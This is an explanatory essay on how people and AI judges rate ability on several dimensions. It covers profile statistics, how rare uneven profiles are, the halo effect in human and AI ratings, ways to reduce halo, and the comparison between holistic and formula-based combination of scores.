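# How people judge ability on several dimensions, and why unusual combinations of skill are hard to rate

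## What it means to rate ability on several dimensions

People who judge ability usually judge several abilities at once. A teacher marks an essay for its argument and style, an interviewer scores an applicant on technical knowledge and communication, and a software company compares two AI systems on coding and writing. Most of these raters must then reach a single verdict, because they have only one job or contract to award. Two fields study how they do this. Psychometrics, which supplies most of the vocabulary, is the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. Research on judgement and decision-making examines how people form impressions and turn them into choices.

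### Dimensions, profiles and standard scores

A dimension is one ability or quality that a rater scores separately, such as writing or planning. A profile is one person's set of scores on all the dimensions being rated. In *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, Budescu (1980) describes a profile by its level, scatter and shape, a division that the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed in 1949. Level is the average of the scores, scatter is how widely they spread around that average, and shape, as Budescu defines it, is their rank order. Five dimensions allow 120 different shapes.

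A profile of raw marks is hard to interpret because one test may be much harder than another. Someone with 34 out of 50 in mathematics and 7 out of 10 in writing may be stronger in either. *Assessing similarity between profiles* (Cronbach and Gleser, 1953) lists this lack of common units among the general difficulties of comparing profiles. The usual remedy is to convert each mark to a standard score by subtracting the average of a comparison group and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far its members typically lie from their average. A standard score of 0 is then average, and +1 is one standard deviation above average. IQ tests use the same method but set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so an IQ of 130 is a standard score of +2. A person's standard score depends on the comparison group. A mathematician who scores +2 among adults in general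 may score −0.5 among professors of mathematics.

A composite is a single score calculated by multiplying the score on each dimension by a weight and adding up the results. An ordinary average is a composite with equal weights.

Two imaginary candidates illustrate these ideas. Candidate F scores +0.6 in both mathematics and writing, while candidate U scores +2 in mathematics and −1 in writing. If these scores measure ability without error, and abilities in the population follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), F is better than about 73 per cent of people at each ability. U is better than about 98 per cent at mathematics and about 16 per cent at writing. F has a flat profile, meaning that the standard scores lie close together, and U has an uneven one. Their levels are almost the same, since with equal weights the composite is 0.6 for F and 0.5 for U. Cronbach and Gleser also warned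 that reducing a profile to an index loses information. Here it loses nearly all the information about how the candidates differ, because their composites are only 0.1 apart while their scores are 1.4 apart in mathematics and 1.6 apart in writing.

### Why one ability is a guide to another

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across people. It ranges from −1 to +1. A correlation of 0 means the scores have no straight-line relationship, and +1 means one score determines the other exactly.

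People's scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 from schoolchildren's results. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even mathematics and the ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated at 0.45. Psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold, and it is among the best-replicated findings in their field. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *If you are good at one intelligence task…*, gave people tasks from a set of 62 and correlated every task with every other. Of the 1,891 correlations, 1,847 were positive, and the average was 0.41. Even the task least correlated with the others had an average correlation of 0.18 with them. Each participant did only six to eight of the tasks, so the full set of correlations combines data from different subsets of participants, but smaller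 studies with complete data agree. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests and that all 55 correlations were positive.

The size of the correlations depends on how broadly one defines an ability and which abilities one pairs. Bryan and Mayer (2020) pooled 60 articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* and found an average correlation between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the statistical model, for broad abilities such as quantitative reasoning and comprehension. A correlation of 0.6 between F's and U's two abilities is therefore a realistic assumption. In *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, Bryan and Mayer (2021) split abilities by subject matter, using 87 studies and correcting the correlations for measurement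 error. Abilities that deal with numbers, space and abstract patterns correlated at 0.74 with one another, but at only 0.29 with abilities that deal with people, such as recognising emotions. So a good mathematician is quite likely to be good at spatial puzzles and somewhat likely to be good at recognising emotions.

If ability in mathematics and writing correlate at 0.6, a rater who knows only someone's mathematics score can best estimate their writing score by multiplying the mathematics score by 0.6, with both in standard scores. Someone at +2 in mathematics would be estimated at +1.2 in writing. About 93 per cent of people at +2 in mathematics would write better than average, so the estimate is good enough for coarse judgements. It is too imprecise for fine ones, because the middle 95 per cent of these people would range from about −0.4 to +2.8 in writing, or from slightly below average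 to outstanding. The standard deviation of the error is √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8, compared with 1 for a rater who guesses the average for everyone. Knowing the mathematics score therefore reduces the typical error by a fifth. At a correlation of 0.29, the reduction would be about a twenty-fifth.

Scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, a pattern called the positive manifold. The general factor is the single dimension that statistically summarizes this pattern. In the data of Erceg and colleagues, the strongest component accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next accounted for much less. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives 40 to 60 per cent as the typical range for intelligence tests. About half of the variation therefore comes from narrower abilities and error, and profiles like U's arise from that half.

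Psychologists disagree about what the general factor is. The most common view is that it is a real mental capacity that causes performance on all the tests. Others treat it as a consequence of the scores, and they explain the correlations without it in at least two ways. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the sampling model, in which scores on any two tests correlate because the tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, even if no single capacity underlies them all. In the mutualism model, abilities help one another to grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about eighteen months apart. People with larger vocabularies made greater gains in reasoning, and those who reasoned better made greater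 gains in vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted these changes better than two rivals did, including one with a general factor, but a study of two abilities over so short a period cannot settle what causes the correlations among dozens of them.

A rater can guess one human ability from another without settling the dispute over what causes the correlation between them, because the guess depends only on the correlation. The cause matters when the rater is judging something other than a human. Neither shared human mental processes nor a human adolescence gives any reason to expect the same correlations in a machine. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that in current AI systems, skill at one task often fails to predict skill at similar ones.

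### How rare candidate U is

A profile is uneven if its scores are far apart, and unusual if few people have that combination of scores, given how the abilities usually correlate. A short calculation shows that U's profile is both. Schneider (2014) works through this calculation for pairs of test scores in *Difference scores, the absolute deviation, and the half-normal distribution*.

The gap between a person's two standard scores is their mathematics score minus their writing score. Across the population, the gap averages zero. Its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance. Standard scores each have a variance of 1, and their covariance equals their correlation, r, so the gap has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2r and a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r). The standard deviation shrinks as the correlation rises, because the two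 scores have more in common and subtraction cancels what they share.

With r = 0.6, the standard deviation of the gap between mathematics and writing scores is √0.8, or about 0.89. U's gap is 3, or 3.35 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, about 1 person in 2,500 has a gap at least that large in that direction. If mathematics and writing were uncorrelated, the standard deviation would be 1.41, U's gap would be 2.12 standard deviations, and about 1 person in 59 would have one at least as large.

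| Correlation between the two abilities | Standard deviation of the gap | People with a gap of 3 or more in U's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | about 1 in 59 |
| 0.29 (numbers or space with people-centred abilities) | 1.19 | about 1 in 170 |
| 0.41 (average of 62 narrow tasks) | 1.09 | about 1 in 350 |
| 0.6 (running example) | 0.89 | about 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.74 (abilities with numbers, space and patterns) | 0.72 | about 1 in 63,000 |

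Smaller gaps are common. Schneider gives the example of a person who scores 95 and 75 on two tests of the same ability that correlate at 0.64. About 11.6 per cent of people would show a gap of at least 20 points in one direction or the other. At a correlation of 0.6, the average gap, ignoring its direction, is about 0.7 standard deviations, or 11 IQ points, so perfectly flat profiles like F's are an idealisation too.

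The reliability of a figure like 1 in 2,500 depends on how well the bell curve describes ability at the extremes. Schneider grants that few variables in nature follow this distribution exactly, but he thinks it describes cognitive ability reasonably well. *A Modification of the Payne-Jones Method of Identifying Abnormal Differences* concerns a similar formula that two psychologists published in 1957. That formula has generally come close to the frequencies of gaps in actual test data, but it underestimates how common large gaps are among children with high overall IQs. This bias would matter more for someone at +3 and 0 than for U, whose average is only a little above the population's.

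A bigger qualification is that the figure applies to only one pair of abilities and one direction, chosen in advance. Most real profiles have more dimensions, and each added dimension creates more pairs. Among people scored on ten abilities that all correlate at 0.6, about 3 in 100 would have a gap of 3 or more between some pair. An employer who reads thousands of applications will hardly ever see U's exact combination. They will fairly often see people who are as uneven as U in one way or another, but will learn little from one such person about the next.

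### Three questions about the same person

"How good is U?" can mean how good U is on each dimension, how good U is overall, or how good U is for a given purpose. People switch between these meanings without noticing. This does little harm with F, who is a bit above average in every sense, but with U the answer depends on which meaning they use.

U has some actual level of ability on each separate dimension, such as writing, so a rating of it can be wrong. Schneider (2022), in *Statistical and Clinical Interpretation Guidelines for School Neuropsychological Assessment*, distinguishes the score a person would get on a perfect measure of an ability, which he calls the construct score, from the score they get on the day. Part of the difference is luck. His example is a child whose long-run average on a test would be 85; with typical errors of 5 points, a single sitting will seldom give less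 than 70 or more than 100. The rest is systematic error, which recurs at every sitting. For example, a mathematics test with wordy questions gives too low a score to everyone who reads badly, so it would hide U's talent. Human raters also make a systematic error called the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone pulls the ratings of separate dimensions towards it.

Chance errors affect the gap between two test scores more than they affect either score alone. Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that does not come from chance errors. Suppose two tests each have a respectable reliability of 0.8, and their scores correlate at 0.6. Half of the variation in the gaps between their scores is then error, and the best estimate of the real gap behind an observed gap of 3 is about 1.5. The running example assumes that scores contain no chance errors, but interviewers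 can't assume this, so they have good statistical reason to be somewhat suspicious of a very uneven set of scores.

Whether someone is good for a purpose also has a right answer if the purpose has a result we can check, such as grades in an engineering degree. That answer can differ sharply from the one for overall ability. Coyle (2018), in *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, reviews research that splits admissions-test scores into level, the sum of a person's mathematics and verbal scores, and tilt, the difference between them. In a long-running American study of gifted children, who took the test at about 12, level was associated with later income and education. Tilt predicted the field of achievement. Those who scored higher in mathematics than in verbal ability tended to earn patents and work in engineering, while those with the opposite tilt tended to write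 books and work in journalism. Coyle and his colleagues found the same pattern in college subjects and jobs in a nationally representative sample.

A choice of subject reflects taste as well as talent, so grades are a better test of how well someone does. Coyle and colleagues also had grades for 160,670 students. After they removed the general factor, the remainder of the mathematics score was associated with higher grades in science and engineering and lower grades in the humanities. The remainder of the verbal scores showed the reverse. These effects were modest, averaging about 0.17 on a scale where a perfect relation would be 1. Older research that Coyle cites attributes 80 to 90 per cent of what tests can predict about academic achievement to the general factor. For broad purposes, then, overall level accounts for most of what tests can predict. For narrow ones, *Intelligence Process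 vs. Content and Academic Performance* argues that the best predictors match the performance in breadth and content. An employer should prefer U to F for a job that is nearly all mathematics, but not for a job writing speeches.

The remaining question is how good someone is overall, with no purpose given. It has a right answer when one profile dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A rater who prefers the weaker profile is then mistaken. But neither F nor U dominates the other. F is ahead by 0.1 with equal weights, and U is ahead if mathematics counts for slightly more than half. Until someone sets the weights, there is no fact about which is better overall, so a rater who prefers either one is not mistaken.

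The general factor may be the best single summary of the scores, but it doesn't determine how much each ability should count in an overall rating. Its weights depend on how scores vary together in a particular collection of tests, and a different collection gives somewhat different weights. A test also doesn't deserve more weight in a hiring decision just because it correlates well with other tests. Someone can answer the question by choosing to define "good overall" as standing on the general factor, but the scores don't require that definition.

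Comparing F and U therefore takes several steps, and the rater can make a mistake at each one. The rater has to assess the abilities shown in the evidence, estimate the ones that aren't shown, combine them all into one impression of each candidate, and compare the two impressions.

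## How a general impression spreads to ratings of separate abilities

The halo effect, or halo, can keep a rater from judging someone's abilities separately, even when the rater has good evidence about each one. The name comes from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike.

### Thorndike's officers

Thorndike (1920) studied ratings that United States Army officers gave their men on a standard scale. The officers rated each man separately on physique, intelligence, leadership, character and general value to the service. In one officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character.

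Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even". Physique is a poor guide to intelligence, so ratings of the two should not have correlated so strongly, and an officer who judged each quality separately should have found some pairs closely related and others hardly at all. The correlations for the next three raters were lower but just as even. On average, physique correlated at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

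Thorndike's best example was skill as a pilot, which he regarded as a specialised ability. He expected it to correlate with merit as an officer at 0.25 at most, but ratings of the two correlated at 0.67 on average. According to the early handbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, that average came from eight judges.

Thorndike's comparison is the weak point in his argument because he knew how the ratings correlated but had no measurements of how the qualities themselves did. He relied on a well-informed expectation instead, and psychologists later argued for decades about whether that was good enough.

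### A model of halo

A simple formula shows what halo does to a profile. Suppose that

rating on a dimension = (1 − L) × true score + L × the person's average score,

where L is the strength of the halo. At L = 0 the rater judges every dimension on its own evidence, and at L = 1 the rater gives the person the same score for everything.

When L = 0.5, candidate F's ratings are exactly right because F's two scores are the same. Candidate U's +2 in mathematics becomes +1.25, and U's −1 in writing becomes −0.25. The error from halo is therefore zero for a flat profile and grows as the profile becomes more uneven.

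U's gap has shrunk from 3 to 1.5, so U looks much less unusual. If the two abilities correlate at 0.6, about 1 person in 21 really has a gap of 1.5 or more in U's direction, compared with 1 in 2,500 for a gap of 3. Someone with +1.4 in both abilities keeps that score and so is now rated above U in mathematics, despite being weaker at it. U's average is still 0.5, so an employer who checks only the averages will not notice the error.

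The formula also produces both of the patterns Thorndike complained about. The table shows the correlation between ratings of two abilities for several values of the true correlation between those abilities, assuming the ratings contain no chance errors.

| True correlation | Ratings, L = 0.25 | Ratings, L = 0.5 | Ratings, L = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
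| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

As L rises, the correlations between ratings become higher and closer together. When the true correlations range from 0 to 0.74, the ratings correlate between 0.60 and 0.93 at L = 0.5, and between 0.88 and 0.98 at L = 0.75. If Thorndike was right that flying and merit as an officer correlate at no more than 0.25, an L of about 0.43 is enough to produce his correlation of 0.67 between the ratings, so L = 0.5 is not an extreme assumption.

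The formula can understate raters' errors because it assumes that their general impression matches the person's actual average on the dimensions they are rating. The impression can also come from other things. If an interviewer forms a general impression of +2 because F is charming, a halo of 0.5 raises both of F's ratings from 0.6 to 1.3. Halo leaves a flat profile unchanged only if the general impression is accurate.

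### Separating halo from true correlation

Correlations between ratings cannot prove that halo exists, because Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, identified two other possible explanations. The qualities may really go together, and the rater may have observed this accurately. Raters may also differ in taste. For example, a football player may like hearty, brawny men, while a drama student may like witty, lean ones. If brawny men tend to be hearty and lean men tend to be witty, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate, even though neither rating influenced the other.

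Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the general impression and holding everything else constant. Nisbett and Wilson filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent. He was warm in one and said he enjoyed discussion with students, while in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one version. On an eight-point scale, average liking was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one.

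The students also rated his appearance, his mannerisms and his accent. Most of those who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students were evenly split on his accent after the warm interview but overwhelmingly disliked it after the cold one. Nisbett and Wilson's test statistics imply large differences, of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. He might have smiled more in the warm interview, so they showed the films without sound to another 34 students. Those students rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions, so it was what he said that had changed how the first students saw him.

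Most of the students Nisbett and Wilson asked denied that how much they liked the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that the instructor's looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Raters may therefore sincerely say that they judged each quality on its merits, but this is weak evidence that they did.

A general impression can come from what raters hear about a person beforehand. In *The Power of One Word to Paint a Halo or a Horn* (2023), people attending a medical education conference all watched the same video of a trainee with a patient. Beforehand, they were told that the trainee was either "above-average" or "below-average". The average score was 15.10 out of 30 after the favourable description and 12.49 after the unfavourable one, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The experiment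 measured total scores, so it doesn't show how the word affected each dimension.

These experiments establish that general impressions change specific ratings. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988) tested whether raters also notice which abilities go together, using sets of videotaped performances that differed widely in how strongly the rated dimensions correlated. Researchers in this field call that correlation true halo. The correlations between ratings followed true halo only slightly, and only extreme differences between the sets produced reliable differences in the ratings. Ratings overstated the correlation only when the true correlation was small.

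Chance errors in real ratings can explain that last result, even though the model above predicts some inflation whenever the true correlation is below 1. These errors lower correlations. Halo can greatly raise the correlation between nearly unrelated abilities, but it has little room to raise one that is already strong, so a modest amount of chance error can cancel its effect. Ratings are therefore most misleading for the least related abilities, which are also the ones on which people most often have uneven profiles.

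Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found that raters did not rely more on their general impression when the dimensions really were related. The general impression had a similar influence on every dimension, however much the true correlations varied. They also found that raters draw on both their memories of what the person did and their general impression, and that the two affect ratings independently. These findings roughly match the formula, which uses the same L for all dimensions.

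L probably does vary with how strongly people react to someone. In another experiment, raters reported how much they liked five people and, a week later, scored them on 16 traits such as carefulness and sense of humour. For the three people who provoked no strong feelings, the correlations between liking and the average trait rating were between 0.26 and 0.36. For the two who did, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.76. Some of that difference may arise simply because a correlation tends to rise when scores are more spread out.

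### Ratings in hospitals and workplaces

Medical schools have collected very many ratings of doctors on several dimensions, because regulators require them. The American body that accredits specialist training (ACGME) asks supervisors to rate trainee doctors (residents) on six competencies, including medical knowledge, professionalism and communication. In *Challenges in measuring ACGME competencies*, Natesan, Batley and colleagues (2018) analysed 531 of these evaluations from the emergency department of a teaching hospital in Beirut and 93 from its neurology department. They concluded that supervisors do not distinguish between the competencies, and that any one rating could replace the other five.

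Their data support a weaker conclusion. They cite coefficients close to 1 for every competency on a single underlying factor, but these coefficients are unstandardised, with medical knowledge fixed at 1 for reference. Values near 1 mean that the ratings change by similar amounts as the factor changes, which can be true even when the ratings are far from interchangeable. The internal consistency of the six ratings is a better guide. It was 0.93 in emergency medicine and 0.95 in neurology, which implies average correlations of about 0.69 and 0.76 between any two ratings. These correlations are high, but real abilities sometimes correlate as strongly.

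The same study has stronger evidence that the supervisors themselves contributed to the correlations between ratings. In the emergency department, internal consistency ranged from 0.86 to 0.985 between evaluators, which corresponds to average correlations between competencies of about 0.51 and 0.92. The department's evaluations covered 58 residents, and the six evaluators with the most data had each rated at least 36, so they were largely judging the same people. The true correlation between, say, knowledge and professionalism among those residents can't be 0.51 for one supervisor and 0.92 for another, so much of the difference must come from the supervisors. Few of them were simply giving a resident the same mark for everything, because identical marks for all six competencies made up less than 7 per cent of the data.

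Longer rating forms do not solve the problem. When supervisors rated 63 residents on 19 items over nine rotations, a single factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, so the ratings seem closer to one overall opinion than to 19 separate ones. In Erceg and colleagues' test scores from 62 different tasks, the strongest component accounted for 45 per cent. The comparison is rough, since medical competencies may be more closely related than puzzles are.

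A second kind of evidence comes from having several people rate the same person, which lets researchers separate the variation due to differences between the people rated from the variation due to differences between raters. In more than 1,800 evaluations of 155 medical students, differences between students accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in ratings and differences between raters for 67 per cent.

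Workplace ratings look similar. Many firms collect ratings of an employee from bosses, colleagues and subordinates. In *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, Hoffman and colleagues (2010) describe idiosyncratic rater effects, where all of one rater's scores rise and fall together but do not follow other raters' scores. They report that Mount and colleagues attributed 72 per cent of the variation in such ratings to these effects, and that Scullen and colleagues attributed an average of 58 per cent across two large samples.

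Not all of that is halo. Some raters are strict or generous with everyone, which raises or lowers a person's ratings overall without flattening the profile. Colleagues also see different sides of someone, so two raters may disagree and both be right about what they saw. The figures set an upper limit on the halo specific to one rater, but they don't measure halo that all the raters share.

### When leaning on the general impression helps

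Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, argued that every part of the traditional view of halo was wrong or doubtful. That view held that halo was common, inflated correlations, could be divided into true and illusory parts, and did harm. Because nobody could cleanly separate the real correlations from the illusory ones, they called for a moratorium on using statistical indices of halo as outcome measures in applied research. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) had already found that researchers disagreed about how to define errors such as halo, and even more about how to calculate them.

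The halo effect can make ratings more accurate when evidence about each ability is unreliable and the abilities tend to go together, because evidence about one then helps in judging the other. For example, an interviewer who sees brilliant mathematics and one clumsy paragraph should suspect that the paragraph understates the candidate's writing ability.

In the earlier example of two tests with a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, the best estimate of the real gap was half the observed gap. A halo of 0.5 also halves the gap. Suppose U's +2 and −1 are scores on two such tests, so they contain measurement error. The best estimates of U's abilities, on the same scale, are then about +1.19 and −0.31. The rater with the halo gives +1.25 and −0.25, each within about 0.06 of the best estimate.

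Across all candidates, this rater's average squared error in judging the gap is 0.2, against 0.4 for a rater who takes each score at face value. The halo reduces the expected error for the roughly 11 people in 12 whose real gap is below about 1.1, but increases it for the rest. For someone whose real gap is 3, the expected squared error rises from 0.4 to 2.35. A personnel department that adopted this halo could correctly report that its ratings had become more accurate, yet be systematically wrong about highly uneven candidates.

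So the defence is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on conditions that raters often don't meet.

- The abilities have to be correlated. If the two test scores in the example did not correlate at all, the best estimates for U would be +1.6 and −0.8, and the right amount of halo would be zero. Solomonson and Lance's raters did not adjust in this way, because their general impressions influenced all dimensions about equally.
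- The evidence has to be weak. With a long and reliable test of each ability, there is little error to correct. The general impression then only removes real differences.
- The impression has to come from something relevant. A warm manner in an interview told Nisbett and Wilson's students nothing about the instructor's accent.
- Nobody should make the correction twice. If an interviewer has already pulled U's scores together and a statistician then shrinks the gap again for unreliability, U's gap of 3 ends up at 0.75.

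The defence is also weaker when the rater is judging a machine, to which the human correlations may not apply.

### Ratings of AI answers

Companies that build AI chatbots rely heavily on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers to compare and train their systems. Raters usually give one overall score or pick the better of two answers. Researchers began to examine these ratings closely in 2023, when the systems were much weaker than they are now.

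In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found a halo effect. They had online workers check answers for ten kinds of error, such as irrelevance, repetition and false statements. Some answers responded to a different question from the one shown. This made them irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the question. The workers still marked these answers as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions, though not more repetition. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly decide an answer is bad and then expect to find mistakes in it. Repetition is easy to see, so expectations have less influence on whether workers report it.

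The researchers then used hidden instructions to tell the AI systems to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. They checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate how many errors there really were. Workers missed errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Workers also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their own count isn't a neutral standard, but their bias could explain the result only if it ran in opposite directions for the two tones. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings, though the correlation alone doesn't show which caused which.

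Wu and Aji (2023) studied overall preference in another experiment, *Style Over Substance*. They prepared 12 versions of answers to 40 general questions. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, some had the spelling or grammar of a language learner, and half were short. One of the faulty answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Judges compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

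Online workers rated full-length correct answers at 1,091, full-length answers with several major factual errors at 1,025, and short correct answers at 970. At those ratings, a worker would choose the full-length answer with errors over the short correct one about 58 per cent of the time. Judges with postgraduate degrees rated the same three kinds of answer at 1,162, 892 and 1,029, so they would choose the short correct answer over the one with errors about 69 per cent of the time. These judges compared only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, so their ratings are less precise.

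A worker who prefers a long, wrong answer may have missed the error, or noticed it and cared more about detail, so the preference is not necessarily halo. Wu and Aji had both online workers and GPT-4, an AI system, score accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This clearly improved GPT-4's judgements, especially on accuracy, but made no significant difference to the workers' judgements. Asking for a separate accuracy score does not help much if the person giving it hasn't checked the facts, because they then have only their general impression to go on.

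AI systems now do much of this judging, and researchers have tested them for halo too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam on five competencies each. A statistical model estimated the expected score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli then measured halo by how strongly the differences between actual and expected scores correlated across competencies. The correlation is positive if, for example, a judge that scores an essay's grammar higher than expected also tends to score its argument higher than expected. It averaged 0.26 across the AI models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

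The models at first seemed to show more halo than people. On the same index, trained human markers scored between 0 and 0.07 for one set of English essays and 0.26 for another. Sunkavalli then had the models mark those essays and analysed the human and machine marks together, which reversed the result. On the first set, the models had a median of 0.19 and the two human markers scored 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the models had 0.37 and the humans 0.53 and 0.59. The human marks were the same as before, but their halo index had risen several-fold on one set and doubled on the other because the statistical model now included other raters. Sunkavalli treats the question of whether models or people show more halo as open, which seems right, and the reversal supports the complaint of Murphy and his colleagues about such indices.

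### Remedies

*Procedures in employment psychology* warned long ago that the average rater would not overcome this bias without help from the rating scale. Just telling people about the halo effect seems unlikely to help, because Nisbett and Wilson's students could not detect it in themselves even when asked directly. The more useful remedies change what raters see and the order in which they see it.

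A rater can score every candidate's mathematics before looking at anyone's writing, instead of rating F on everything and then U on everything. By the time she reaches U's writing, U's brilliant mathematics is no longer fresh in her mind. The clearest measured effect comes from AI models. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each competency in a separate request, so that the model had no record of its other scores for the essay. The median halo index fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. The test was exploratory and covered only one type of essay, but it compared the same models on the same essays, which avoids most of the trouble with comparing indices across studies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses one criterion at a time as its default, and cites halo in both people and AI judges as the reason.

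Scoring each ability separately probably helps human markers less, because a marker who was impressed by U an hour ago may recognise the name, whereas each separate request to an AI model starts afresh. Removing names from the papers would help. The halo measured in the AI models fell by only about half, and one likely reason is that a judge has to read the whole essay to score any part of it, so bad spelling is still visible when the judge is supposed to be thinking about the argument.

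**Specific ratings before the overall one.** Hosking and colleagues found that workers' overall scores correlated more closely with almost every type of error when they had checked for particular errors first than when they gave only an overall score. Hearing an overall judgement first probably affects specific ratings too, since the conference audience who heard one word of overall judgement in advance shifted their scores by 2.61 points out of 30. An employer can easily limit this influence by keeping earlier interviewers' verdicts from later interviewers until the later ones have written down their own scores. The drawback of checking for specific errors first is that raters will give extra weight to whatever is on the checklist.

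Many forms explain what each score means, for example by describing the behaviour that deserves a 2 or a 5. This is meant to make raters compare the person with a description rather than a feeling. The form in Natesan and colleagues' study had such descriptions, yet its six ratings still correlated at about 0.7. Nobody had trained the supervisors to use the form, so the study doesn't show how well descriptions work when combined with training. But Hoffman and colleagues, summarising earlier research, say that large rater effects have persisted despite various interventions designed to reduce them. Better wording is worth having, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone.

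Where a direct measure exists, using it may be better than refining the rating. Natesan and colleagues suggest measuring how long a resident takes to treat emergency patients, or how many of those patients come back within 72 hours. Some residents get harder cases, which can distort these figures, but a supervisor's fondness for the resident does not affect them.

**Averaging marks from several raters** reduces the errors they make independently. The variance of these errors is divided by the number of raters, so four raters halve the typical error. In the medical-student evaluations, 10 per cent of the variation came from students, 67 per cent from raters and 23 per cent from everything else. If each student has a different set of raters, and all the variation that doesn't come from students is independent from one rater to the next, it takes 36 raters per student before 80 per cent of the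 variation in average marks reflects the students. If the same raters mark everyone, their strictness affects all students equally and doesn't change the comparison between them, so about ten raters are enough.

Averaging ratings makes them more accurate only if the raters are different. Sunkavalli found that asking the same AI model to mark an essay repeatedly made its average score more stable but no closer to the human marks. Averaging also cannot remove an impression that all the raters share. Nisbett and Wilson averaged ratings from dozens of students, and the group who had seen the instructor being cold still rated his accent worse. When a panel watches the same charming interview, its members will agree about the candidate, and their agreement will be easy to mistake for accuracy.

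Giving each marker only part of the evidence deals with shared impressions more directly. If one person marks U's mathematics paper and another, who has never seen it, marks U's essay, neither can carry an impression from one paper to the other. Each mark will then contain all of its chance error, because no general impression evens it out. A formula can correct for that error afterwards, using the measured reliability of the tests and the true correlation between the abilities, and it will apply the same correction to every candidate.

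## How people combine several abilities into one verdict

Once an employer has scored each candidate on each dimension, someone has to turn those scores into a decision. In holistic combination, which psychologists also call clinical, a person looks over the scores and forms an overall verdict in their head. In mechanical combination, also called statistical or actuarial, the verdict comes from a fixed rule, such as adding up the scores, so everyone who applies the rule to the same scores gets the same answer.

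The distinction is only about how the information is combined. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, point out that a rule can use subjective material, such as an interviewer's impression, as long as someone has put a number on it. One of their examples is the Apgar score. Hospital staff give a newborn 0, 1 or 2 for each of heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, using judgement for signs such as muscle tone, and then add up the five numbers.

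### Comparing judges with formulas

Researchers compare the two methods by giving a judge and a formula the same information about the same people. They then correlate each set of predictions with what happened later, such as the grades students earned. This correlation is called validity. Such tests can show who is good for a particular purpose, but not overall.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study in which Einhorn had pathologists examine tissue from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. The pathologists rated each slide on nine dimensions and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A statistical combination of the nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly well, so the pathologists had noticed useful information but lost it when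 they formed their overall ratings.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of this kind on health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than judges on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and judges in 6 to 16 per cent. In one version of the analysis, reported by Grove and Meehl (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 64 of 136 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the judge and 64 were roughly equal. A study counted as favouring one side if the difference was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct.

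Grove and Meehl found no field or profession in which judges reliably did better than the formula, even though the judges had more information in most of these studies and never had less. But judges and formulas did about equally well in nearly half the studies, so the evidence that formulas are rarely worse is stronger than the evidence that they are usually better.

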